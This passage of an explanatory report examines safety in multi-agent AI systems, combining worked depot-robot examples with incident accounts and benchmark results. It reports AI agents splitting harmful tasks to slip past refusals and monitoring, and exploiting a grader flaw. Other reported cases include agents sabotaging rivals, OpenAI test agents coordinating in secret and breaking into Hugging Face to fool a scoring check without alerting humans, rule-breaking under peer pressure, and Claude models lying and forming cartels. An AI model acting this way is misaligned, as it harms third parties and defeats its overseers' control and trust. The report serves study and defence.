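| Mesh with shared memory | 8.0% | 97.6% | 15.0% | 62.0% | 18.2% |

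In the browser tests, splitting the work between two specialists nearly quadrupled the share of harmful tasks completed. Refusals during planning fell from 75% to 40%. Hagag and colleagues explain that each specialist received a harmless-looking step, such as a click, while the coordinator split up the task without judging whether it was safe. The design also did slightly better than a single agent on ordinary tasks, so a buyer who tested only for usefulness might have chosen it.

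Agents in the mesh could see the whole goal, and they refused more often. They completed only 34 of the 42 ordinary browser tasks with private memories, but 41 with shared memory. On the desktop, however, the mesh with shared memory had the highest rate of harmful completions, at eight of 44 tasks. A single agent completed two, so the difference is only six tasks. The desktop tests also don't show whether safety reduced usefulness, because the teams completed none of the ordinary tasks and the single agent completed one of 50.

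The chain did worst on code, where its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested a program in that order. A harmful request may have looked like a normal specification by the time it reached the later agents. No layout was safest in all three environments.

The choice of model mattered as much as the layout. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL's harmful completions in the browser rose from 9% to 40%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% in every division of roles. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the table is stronger evidence that design can matter than it is of how often a current team would comply. Small differences also deserve little weight. Hagag and colleagues rechecked a tenth of the remaining logs and found scoring discrepancies in 7% of that sample. They corrected those discrepancies, but the logs they did not recheck may contain similar errors.

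These tests involved a malicious user and honest agents. They didn't cover prompt injection through outside content, poisoned memories or hostile team members. The mesh might do much worse against text that spreads from agent to agent, because every agent can pass it directly to all the others.

### Teams that fail without an attacker

Hagag and colleagues cite a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025), who examined more than 1,600 recorded runs of agent teams and identified 14 kinds of failure. These cover poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes and inadequate checks of the finished work.

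The layout of the network affects how these errors add up. Suppose four agents work in a chain, and each independently has a 5% chance of introducing an error that the later ones don't notice. The result is wrong in 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of cases. A reviewer that catches 80% of the wrong results reduces this to 3.7%, but one that runs on the same model as the other agents may miss the same errors and catch far fewer. In a star, where one agent coordinates all the specialists, a single mistake by the coordinator can misdirect them all.

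Shared memory can spread bad methods as quickly as good ones. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes an account by Google DeepMind researchers of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematical problems. After the group had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the program that graded the answers. The exploit spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems. Some agents hesitated at first but then adopted it under competitive pressure. No attacker had planted the exploit, but poisoned content would have spread through the library in the same way.

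### Contacts, control and memory

Restricting which agents can message each other lowers c, the number of agents that a planted message can reach from each compromised one. At the depot, the dispatch agent could accept messages only from the planning agent, so nothing in a supplier's email would reach the robots directly. But a warning that an aisle is blocked would also have to pass through the planning agent, and could get lost on the way. Limiting contacts therefore protects against attacks that spread, but causes more failures among honest agents that receive too little information. An alarm channel with a few fixed messages, such as "stop" and "aisle 3 blocked", would reduce these failures.

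A central coordinator lets staff inspect messages and halt the team from one place, but an attacker who compromises it can affect all the other agents. Agents can check each other instead, although attackers can exploit those checks. Researchers at Microsoft observed a network in which an attacker could use a trusted agent's reputation to support a false claim. Other agents then backed the claim until there was convincing but fabricated evidence for it. The attacker could also take over the process agents used to verify claims.

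Inspection works only if people can understand the messages. In Emergence World 2, according to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, agents invented their own expressions without being told to. The share of messages the researchers couldn't understand peaked at nearly 55% in the Gemini town but almost always stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns. Forms with fixed fields would help here too, and would reduce misunderstandings between honest agents.

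Giving each agent a separate memory slows the spread of planted content and honest mistakes, but it also stops agents from learning from each other. The separation has to include ordinary files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes agents that left harmful goals in a memory system for later agents to pursue. When researchers disabled that system, some of the agents used shared files instead.

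A depot that needs a shared memory can record where each entry came from. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) proposes a memory manager that tracks each entry's origin, trustworthiness, who may use it and what happened when agents relied on it. If an email turns out to be malicious, staff can then find the entries derived from it. The depot could also give entries an expiry date, so that an instruction such as "skip the brake test" lapses after a day, whether an attacker or a colleague wrote it.

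### Permissions, senders and untrusted text

Under least privilege, each agent gets only the permissions its job requires. If the purchasing agent can spend at most €500 a day without approval, that limit holds whether it obeys an attacker or misreads a decimal point. Of the choices considered here, least privilege most clearly helps against both attacks and mistakes.

Restricting agents' tools can still cause problems. The agent that disabled its email client did so because it lacked a narrower tool for deleting a message. Hagag and colleagues' specialist agents each had only a few tools, yet together they completed more harmful browser tasks than a single agent with all the tools, seemingly because they knew too little about the purpose of their work. It would be sensible to limit what each agent can do while still telling it what the task is for, though Hagag and colleagues didn't test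 that combination separately.

Digital signatures would expose a stranger posing as the depot's owner, or a forged memo like the one in Emergence World 2. They wouldn't prevent the brake pad cancellation, because the mail agent would sign its summary with its own valid key. The purchasing agent also needs information showing that the sentence originated in an outside email whose author has no authority over orders.

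Agents should treat messages from their peers as information to check, not as orders. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents in Emergence World 2 accepted other agents' false claims without verifying them and voted to "kill" a fellow agent.

Telling agents to be suspicious is a weak way to do this. Agents in the simulated towns recognised the phishing attack and still used its content, and in Berdoz and colleagues' number games, a warning about malicious peers made honest agents agree less often. Conventional software can enforce the rule more reliably. The depot's purchasing system could accept only a form with a part number and a quantity, and require a member of staff to approve any cancellation. A sentence planted by a supplier could then not cancel an order by itself, but if the brake pads really were defective,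 the mail agent's correct advice would also have to wait for approval.

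## Tracing how attacks and coordination failures cause each other

Attacks and coordination failures are linked in four ways. A defence against attacks can cause a failure among honest agents, for example when an approval rule delays correct advice. An attacker can exploit a weakness in how honest agents interact. Honest agents can mistake a conflict for an attack and retaliate. Finally, a group of agents can attack someone without an outsider controlling it. The evidence for these links ranges from simple arithmetic to one well-documented break-in.

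### An attacker sets off an existing weakness

With a step size of 0.19, ten fully linked robots settle on a common speed, but eleven exceed the stability limit and their speeds diverge. An attacker who gets an eleventh robot admitted to the group can therefore cause this failure without sending any false speeds. Even if the new robot follows the averaging rule, a speed gap of one centimetre per second grows to more than two metres per second after 62 rounds.

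Every robot in this group follows its rule, so a design that tolerates f bad agents offers no protection, however large f is. Signatures don't help either, because the depot has accepted the eleventh robot as a member. The depot could stop the attacker by controlling who joins, or remove the weakness by adjusting the step size whenever the group changes. With a step size of one divided by the number of robots, a fully linked group of any size reaches its average in one round, provided that every robot counts the same number of members.

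The fixed step size is to blame whether an attacker adds the eleventh robot or the depot buys it, so the repair is the same. The attacker still matters, because a depot that never runs more than ten robots could reasonably leave the step size alone if no stranger can join. An attacker can also choose the moment, for example when the convoy is fully loaded. An attack achieves less where the weakness is missing, as on the Polish grid, which according to CERT Polska could have done without the 30 wind and solar farms that day.

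The eleventh robot is a calculated example, not a recorded attack. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay by Anderson published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the closest real case. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used its Claude models for espionage. The hackers had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the campaign when it was split up this way. As with the step size, the weakness existed before the hackers found it. But this case is less clear-cut than the eleventh robot because the hackers were giving the agents their orders.

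### Honest agents mistake a conflict for an attack

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model incompatible instructions. Each copy had its own virtual machine and had to convert the same Python program, held on a fourth machine, to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed each for four hours.

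With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One agent running Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its Rust program as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring script would ignore it.

The conflict began because somebody had given three agents orders that couldn't all be carried out. The agents were right that others were interfering but wrong about the motive. When they retaliated, the attacks they had suspected became real, and agents lost their accounts to colleagues. An investigator who arrived in the third hour could have found malicious code, false identities and locked accounts, and might have started looking for an intruder.

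In 98% of the episodes with Mythos 5, all three agents accepted a truce that ended the conflict. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, typically when one agent locked the others out, or hadn't ended after four hours. In many of the successful episodes, agents removed their malicious code, apologised in writing and asked for a human to decide.

Runs that ended in a truce could still include bad behaviour. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked out its rivals and later restored their access. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest between the languages. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the others gave up on their instructions and the fighting ended, although no person had chosen Rust.

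The results from 120 episodes are consistent with a true truce rate for Mythos 5 of between about 94% and 99.5%. That range applies only to this setting, which was unusually likely to produce a fight. The agents could not satisfy all three instructions, and they had administrator rights on the machine they shared, which they needed to disable each other's accounts. They were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to understand each other and agree on a truce than it would be for a group of different models.

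Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment, so the situation isn't purely artificial. The experiment is good evidence that conflicting instructions can lead to sabotage, but weak evidence of how often they will, because Anthropic doesn't describe the deployment or estimate how often such conflicts occur. An operator can interrupt this escalation early by telling agents who else is working on the same machine and whom to ask when instructions clash.

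### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and intended the agents to work in isolation. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

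OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a second account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The trouble began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck explored the few services they could reach, including a shared store of software packages, and discovered they could leave messages for each other there. OpenAI found that the 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on this improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

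On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. More than 50 agents joined within hours, and about 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They quickly worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained this way, so they began looking for ways to deceive it.

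The agents' search for information about the scoring program led them to Hugging Face. One agent found login details that users had left exposed online and shared them on the board. On 11 July, agents gained access to the company's production systems, where they ran code on 41 machines and later copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program checked the records. The program didn't read them, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the answer it already had. Hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to get past a check that didn't exist. The mistake spread partly through the board, where new arrivals learned about the supposed check from earlier members.

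Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to stop the breach. Agents had used the package store to exchange notes in May, and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a similar test, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The agents' heavy traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it and resumed testing on 7 July, although incident managers didn't yet understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

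### Compromise, accident or neither

Hugging Face suffered an ordinary compromise. Unauthorised agents used stolen access to run code on its machines, and its defenders had to respond as they would to any intruder. OpenAI's own agents are harder to classify because no outsider had taken them over.

Some people regard the incident as an accident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) files it on his blog under "accidental-cyberattacks". In late July, Fortune (2026) went further, writing that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was only completing a task.

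The agents' records contradict that last claim. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their instructions. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised malicious activity and refused to join. A scan of about 1,300 records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

The incident therefore fits neither of the two main categories well. The agents weren't hijacked, but they also weren't honest in the sense of following their assigned rule, which allowed only one way of solving each task. Avižienis and colleagues' category of a deliberate but nonmalicious fault comes closest, since the agents chose to break a rule without aiming to do harm. Agents that arrived later are a special case because they may have taken requests on the board as instructions. This resembles prompt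 injection, except that the text came from other agents in the same test.

This matters when a designer chooses f, the number of faulty agents the system should tolerate. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined it, so no voting rule or filter that relies on an honest majority would have worked in that group. The agents recruited each other, while an outsider would have had to hijack hundreds of them one by one to get the same result.

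Anderson gives a reason to doubt that the group caused the cheating. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easy to persuade. In May, an agent had also used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login without taking part in any joint attack. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The group probably didn't make agents willing to cheat, but it made their cheating far more effective.

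The incident is also weak evidence about agents in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure. However, according to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute also found unplanned cooperation among copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which used public code repositories to coordinate between separate tests.

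The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read it. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

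A case of mistaken identity on the message board ended better than the fight over programming languages. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. A different agent suspected that somebody was deliberately impersonating others. Agents began to sign important messages cryptographically rather than retaliate. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day, although one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

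### How readily agents copy each other

An agent's remark about its peers doesn't prove that they influenced it. Check Point, which sells security software for AI agents, ran an experiment to measure such influence. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Check Point engineer Laurmaa, describes an agent on a finance team that was assigned to write a report. The agent needed a file from a folder it wasn't allowed to open, so the only way to follow the rules was to say it was blocked and ask for help.

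Before each step, the agent read updates from ten fictitious teammates, which Check Point had written in advance. Check Point also adjusted the task so that the agent would break the rule about half the time without any pressure. Arguments for breaking the rule made the agent less likely to break it, as the table shows. The agent was much more likely to open the folder if teammates first promised to obey and then said they had changed their minds. The two sets of runs had different starting points, so results are comparable only within the same set.

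| What the teammates did | Share of runs in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| First set: no pressure | 33% |
| First set: insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% |
| First set: argued that the benefits outweighed the costs | 9% |
| First set: asked for a favour in return | 17% |
| Second set: no teammate changed its mind | 44% |
| Second set: four changed their minds | 74% |
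| Second set: eight changed their minds | 98% |

These rates suggest how a whole group of real agents could come to break a rule. If ten such agents watched each other, about four would break the rule unprompted. Each of the remaining six would then see four teammates change their minds and have a 74% chance of following, so about four more would break it. The last two would almost certainly follow. This assumes that agents that have obeyed once are as easily swayed as the tested agent. Check Point found that messages from real agents that had broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones.

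The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after changing its mind, and never named a teammate as a reason. It gave no explanation about 90% of the time, and otherwise cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. It may therefore have taken its teammates' behaviour as evidence that the rule had changed, rather than given in to pressure. That inference would be reasonable in some offices, and preventing it would call for a different remedy, such as an official place to check the current rules.

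The results come from one unnamed model and one task, which Check Point had tuned to make the decision close. An agent that almost never breaks a rule might be much harder to sway. Check Point also has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need controls outside the model. Comparing the runs is still informative because, within each set, they differed only in what the teammates posted.

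### When hardening damages cooperation

Training agents to resist exploitation may make them worse partners. The main evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs in which models run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson writes that after Anthropic introduced training against adversarial agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds.

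Anthropic's original version of this explanation was less specific. Anderson reports in a footnote that the company blamed both training in business skills and training to resist adversarial agents. It left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and the bad behaviour disappeared. Because Anthropic removed both at once, the comparison can't show how much of the behaviour came from training agents to resist adversaries. Training in business skills alone might also teach an agent to form cartels.

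Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models did, so "disappeared" is also too strong. Andon Labs found no cases of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in those models. Opus 4.8 also performed much worse as a business, so Anthropic's change may have removed some useful skills along with the harmful ones.

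The behaviour returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a rival offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and broke agreements with rivals while earning a record average balance of $11,182. These models differ from Opus 4.8 in many ways, so their results don't show whether hardening was responsible. They do show that models from several generations can behave this way when they have a strong incentive to make money.

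Two other experiments by Anthropic help explain why hardening could go wrong. In one, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Agents did better if they noticed which scout contradicted the others. As the unreliable scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

In the other experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. To choose correctly, agents had to believe a colleague who contradicted the majority. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

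More suspicion would help in the first task but hurt in the second, so Anthropic concludes that raising or lowering trust across the board can't fix both problems. But Mythos 5 did best at both tasks, which suggests that an agent can avoid the conflict if it can judge when to believe a particular source. General suspicion is a cruder approach. In Berdoz and colleagues' number games, merely warning honest agents about malicious peers made them agree less often.

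The evidence for this fourth route is therefore suggestive. Anthropic took the connection seriously enough to change how it trained a model, but nobody has published a test that isolates the effect of hardening. Such a test would compare two models that differ only in hardening, both in groups where every agent is honest and in groups with an adversary.

### Drawing the chain for a given system

An engineer can trace these connections by drawing the events as boxes and the causes as arrows. Working in the following order keeps the engineer from prejudging the result by calling something an "attack" too early.

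1. Write down the loss and who suffers it. The same events were an intrusion for Hugging Face and a loss of control for OpenAI.

2. Work backwards from the loss. For each event, note separately what set it off and what weakness was already there, such as the extra robot and the fixed step size.

3. Draw an arrow only if the later event would have been impossible or less likely without the earlier one. Write beside it whether somebody has observed the connection, tested it or merely assumed it.

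4. For each action, record who took it, whether it broke a rule and whether an outsider directed it. Two boxes in one chain may have different answers.

5. Look for arrows that lead back to an earlier box, as when retaliation confirms a suspicion.

6. Pick the arrows that are easiest to break, add the remedy to the drawing and check what else it changes.

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from peers. The table also lists the weaknesses that let the attack continue. The remedies in the last column are suggestions that follow from the two reports.

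| Event | What was already there | What might have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents look for ways to cheat | Unsolvable tasks and very long runs | An accepted way to report a task as impossible |
| Agents find each other | A shared store that they could write to | A separate store for each agent |
| Hundreds adopt one plan | Readiness to accept requests from peers | An alarm when many agents change course together |
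| Agents enter Hugging Face | Flaws in the store and in Hugging Face's systems, and exposed logins | A second, independent block on internet access |
| The attack lasts for days | Alarms that staff had not connected | Stopping the tests after the alarm in June |

The causal links aren't equally certain. Unsolved tasks made agents far more likely to appear on the board, but some model had solved 7% of the tasks discussed there. Removing the impossible tasks would therefore have greatly reduced activity on the board, but might not have prevented the board from forming. Separate stores would have blocked the main channel for all agents, though a few also exchanged files through outside services.

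The last step in the list matters most when the remedy is a defence. Suppose robot 7 on the depot's loop broadcasts a false speed once, and the staff respond by raising the trimming filter's limit from f = 1 to f = 2. Each robot has only four neighbours, so a robot with two faster and two slower neighbours now discards all four of their speeds. If seven honest robots start at 1.0, 1.2 and so on up to 2.2 m/s, they get stuck at three different speeds (1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 m/s).

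The staff may then mistake the disagreement for a second attack and exclude an honest robot or raise f again. The drawing shows this as an arrow from the remedy back to the suspicion that prompted it. The staff can detect this problem before the change goes live by running the new filter on seven robots they know are honest.

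## Diagnosing a failure and isolating the right agents

When the depot's robots stop agreeing on a speed, staff have to act before they know why. They may shut out a healthy robot if they mistake a breakdown for an attack, while restarting a robot that was actually attacked may let the intruder regain control of it. It helps to start with steps that make sense in either case.

### The order of work

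1. **Limit the harm.** Staff can slow the convoy and widen the gaps, or suspend the purchasing agent's right to cancel orders. These measures help whatever the cause, and are easy to undo.

2. **Keep the records.** Before anyone restarts a robot, staff should copy its memory, its software version, the messages it sent and the messages its neighbours received. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, stresses the value of logs for detection, response and recovery, and gives high priority to backups that someone has tested. The copies should be stored where no agent can change them.

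3. **Test explanations.** Staff should write down at least one attack and one accident that fit the facts, then look for an observation that would differ between the two.

4. **Isolate.** Staff cut off the agents, accounts or files that the tests point to.

5. **Restore.** Staff bring agents back from a copy made before the failure, a few at a time, and watch whether the problem returns.

Actions that limit harm can also destroy records. Switching off a robot, for example, erases its working memory, so it is better to stop the robot safely, cut its radio and leave the power on. If planted text is spreading from agent to agent, staff may have to isolate agents before testing anything, and they should then treat the isolation as temporary.

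### Three signs of an attack

If robot 7 reports a speed of 3 m/s to robot 1 and 1 m/s to robot 6, it may be lying to split the group. But the reports can also differ because robot 7 is braking and a late message made its neighbours compare speeds from different rounds, or because a weak transmitter garbled a message. Two validly signed reports of different speeds for the same round rule out both of these causes, though a bug in robot 7's software could still be responsible. An attacker can avoid this contradiction by sending every robot the same false speed.

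It is also suspicious when the most important robot fails, but a random breakdown among seven robots hits that one a seventh of the time. An attack is therefore at most seven times as likely to hit it as a random breakdown is. The ratio is lower if the most important robot also works hardest and wears out sooner.

A fault that returns after a reset suggests that an intruder still has a way in, but the cause may instead lie outside the robot. For example, if eleven robots use a step size that is safe only for ten, their speeds will start to swing again after every restart. A shared file or memory can also restore what the reset removed, even when no intruder is active. Staff can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as the passwords first and the settings later. An intruder may still be waiting even if the fault doesn't return.

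### What an alarm proves

Many monitors raise an alarm when a residual, the gap between a predicted and a measured value, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the depot predicts each robot's speed from its commands, and ordinary noise gives the residual a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. With a threshold of 0.098 m/s in either direction, the alarm sounds in 5% of periods without an attack. If an attack shifts the measured speed by 0.18 m/s, the alarm sounds in 95% of attacks.

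When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector catches 95% of attacks and sounds in only 5% of periods without one. Suppose 1 period in 1,000 contains an attack. Out of 100,000 periods, 100 contain an attack, and the alarm sounds in 95 of them. It also sounds in 5% of the other 99,900 periods, or 4,995 times. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, come from an attack.

A higher threshold makes each alarm more convincing but misses more attacks, as the table shows for the same 100,000 periods.

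| Threshold | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.098 m/s | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 0.15 m/s | 73 | 270 | 21% |
| 0.20 m/s | 34 | 6 | 84% |

Staff can keep the low threshold and look for a second sign. Suppose a login from an unknown address occurs in half of all attacks but in only 1% of other periods, which makes it 50 times as likely under attack. After the alarm alone, the odds of an attack are 95 to 4,995, a probability of about 1.9%. The login multiplies those odds by 50, to 4,750 to 4,995, which raises the probability to about 49%. A failure of the most important robot is at most seven times as likely under attack, so it would raise the probability from 1.9% to no more than about 12%.

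This multiplication is valid only if the two signs are independent, both when there is an attack and when there isn't. Two alarms that read the same wheel sensor are not independent, because one broken sensor sets off both.

The starting rate of attacks matters just as much. If intruders are known to be targeting depots and 1 period in 20 contains an attack, the original alarm indicates a real attack half the time. A fixed threshold can also become unsuitable when conditions change, such as when a wet floor makes every robot slip. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixed rules work poorly when workloads and attack patterns change. It describes monitoring agents that respond to an alarm by retrieving logs and checking related systems, which collects a second sign automatically.

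How sure staff need to be of an attack depends on what they plan to do. If an unanswered attack does ten times as much harm as a needless isolation, and isolation would stop the attack, then isolating is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The first alarm alone doesn't raise the probability that high, but the alarm and the login together do. Slowing the convoy for a minute does far less harm, so a probability of 1.9% may be enough to justify it.

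An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. If sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, a constant shift of the same size looks like noise in any single reading. Averaging 16 readings with independent errors cuts the standard deviation to 0.0125 m/s, so the shift is now four times the standard deviation. But averaging delays the alarm, and it doesn't help against undetectable attacks, which leave no residual.

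### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic for other businesses, made many websites unreachable. The company's own account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), says that staff at first wrongly suspected a very large attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic.

Cloudflare staff suspected an attack partly because the network failed, recovered and failed again, which was very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it ran on separate equipment and didn't depend on Cloudflare, so some staff concluded that an attacker might be targeting both. In the internal chat, staff worried that the failure might be the latest in a recent series of attacks by Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices.

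The actual cause was a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. Cloudflare uses a model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a program, and every few minutes it sends the machines in its network a file that lists the model's inputs. After the change, the query that produced this file returned duplicate entries. These pushed the file over a limit of 200 inputs, and the software that routes traffic crashed when it read the file.

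The relapses happened because Cloudflare introduced the change to the database gradually. A query produced a new file every five minutes, and the file was faulty only if the query ran on a part of the database that had already received the change. Good and bad files therefore alternated until every part had the change. The status page's failure was a coincidence.

The staff had reason to suspect an attack, because recent attacks had made another more likely and two separate signs seemed to point to one. But the failures recurred on a five-minute schedule inside the company, so comparing the times of the errors and the new files might have revealed the cause sooner. Prince doesn't say how much time staff lost to the wrong theory.

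Staff reduced the damage before they fixed the cause. At 13:05 they made two affected services bypass the current routing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the file had triggered the outage, and at 14:24 they stopped the production of new files. They tested an older file, saw the system recover, and sent that file to the whole network. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

Diagnosis and recovery caused further problems. Debugging tools that added information to each error used so much computing power that they slowed the network. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard, and full service did not return until 17:06.

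Staff had to isolate the bad file rather than individual machines, because healthy machines kept receiving it. Cloudflare had made the permissions change partly to improve security. On 5 December, Cloudflare had another outage, also not caused by an attack. It lasted about 25 minutes and came after Cloudflare changed its configuration to protect customers from a newly discovered software vulnerability.

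### Tracing a failure in a team of language models

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a language-model agent can fail silently, with no crash to investigate, and that an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. Failure attribution means finding the step that caused the failure and the agent responsible. Researchers usually look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

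A team's wrong answer can appear several steps after the mistake that caused it. In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A browsing agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, but another agent overlooked one film in it at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. DeFA finds the step where the mistake occurred by having a model record which earlier information each later step used, and then trace suspicious steps backwards and forwards.

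The table shows the highest accuracy reported by Deng and colleagues and in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), is a benchmark of failed team runs. Who&When Pro is a later benchmark with planted errors, and LongRCA contains much longer runs.

| Benchmark | Failed runs tested | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
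| Who&When Pro, text only | 300 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA, 156 steps on average | 1,140 | 54.2% | 23.6% |

The agent figure for Who&When Pro comes from the 89 runs suitable for that measure. The two LongRCA figures come from different methods. Naming the agent is easier than finding the step, because an agent usually acts several times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that any of the agent's steps then counts as a correct answer.

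Diagnosing failures is still difficult with a newer model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA correctly identified the agent at fault in 69.6% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 46.2%. When Sonnet 5.5 just read each whole record, it identified the agent almost as often (65.8%) but the step in only 28.3% of runs.

Giving a model more text can make its diagnosis less accurate. CoLFA starts from the final answer and follows handoffs between agents back to earlier steps, so the model reads only selected steps in detail. On LongRCA with a DeepSeek model, it found the exact step that caused the failure in 21.8% of runs. Giving the same model the full text of every step more than doubled the amount of text and lowered accuracy to 17.9%.

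LongRCA is harder than Who&When both because of its length and because the model has less information. Luo and colleagues told the model the correct answer to each task on Who&When but not on LongRCA. Staff who investigate a real failure may not know the correct answer either.

The high scores on Who&When Pro call for more caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers planted one error in a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This gives good evidence that the planted error caused the failure, but the error may also stand out. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately. In the two agent systems that recorded their reasoning, the classifier found 95% to 100% of the planted errors.

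In one of those systems, the agents' recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's answers found nearly every error, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when reasoning continued after the error. Scores for general models without this training fell by at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues prompted general models, so this flaw probably doesn't explain most of DeFA's score. Planted errors may still be easier to find than natural ones.

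On another benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors overall, but their results differed between planted errors and natural failures. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1. On natural failures, GPT-4.1 found 54.5% and the classifier 20.0%. The natural failures came largely from different kinds of task than the planted errors, which may explain part of the gap. A depot should still choose a diagnostic tool by its results on natural failures like its own.

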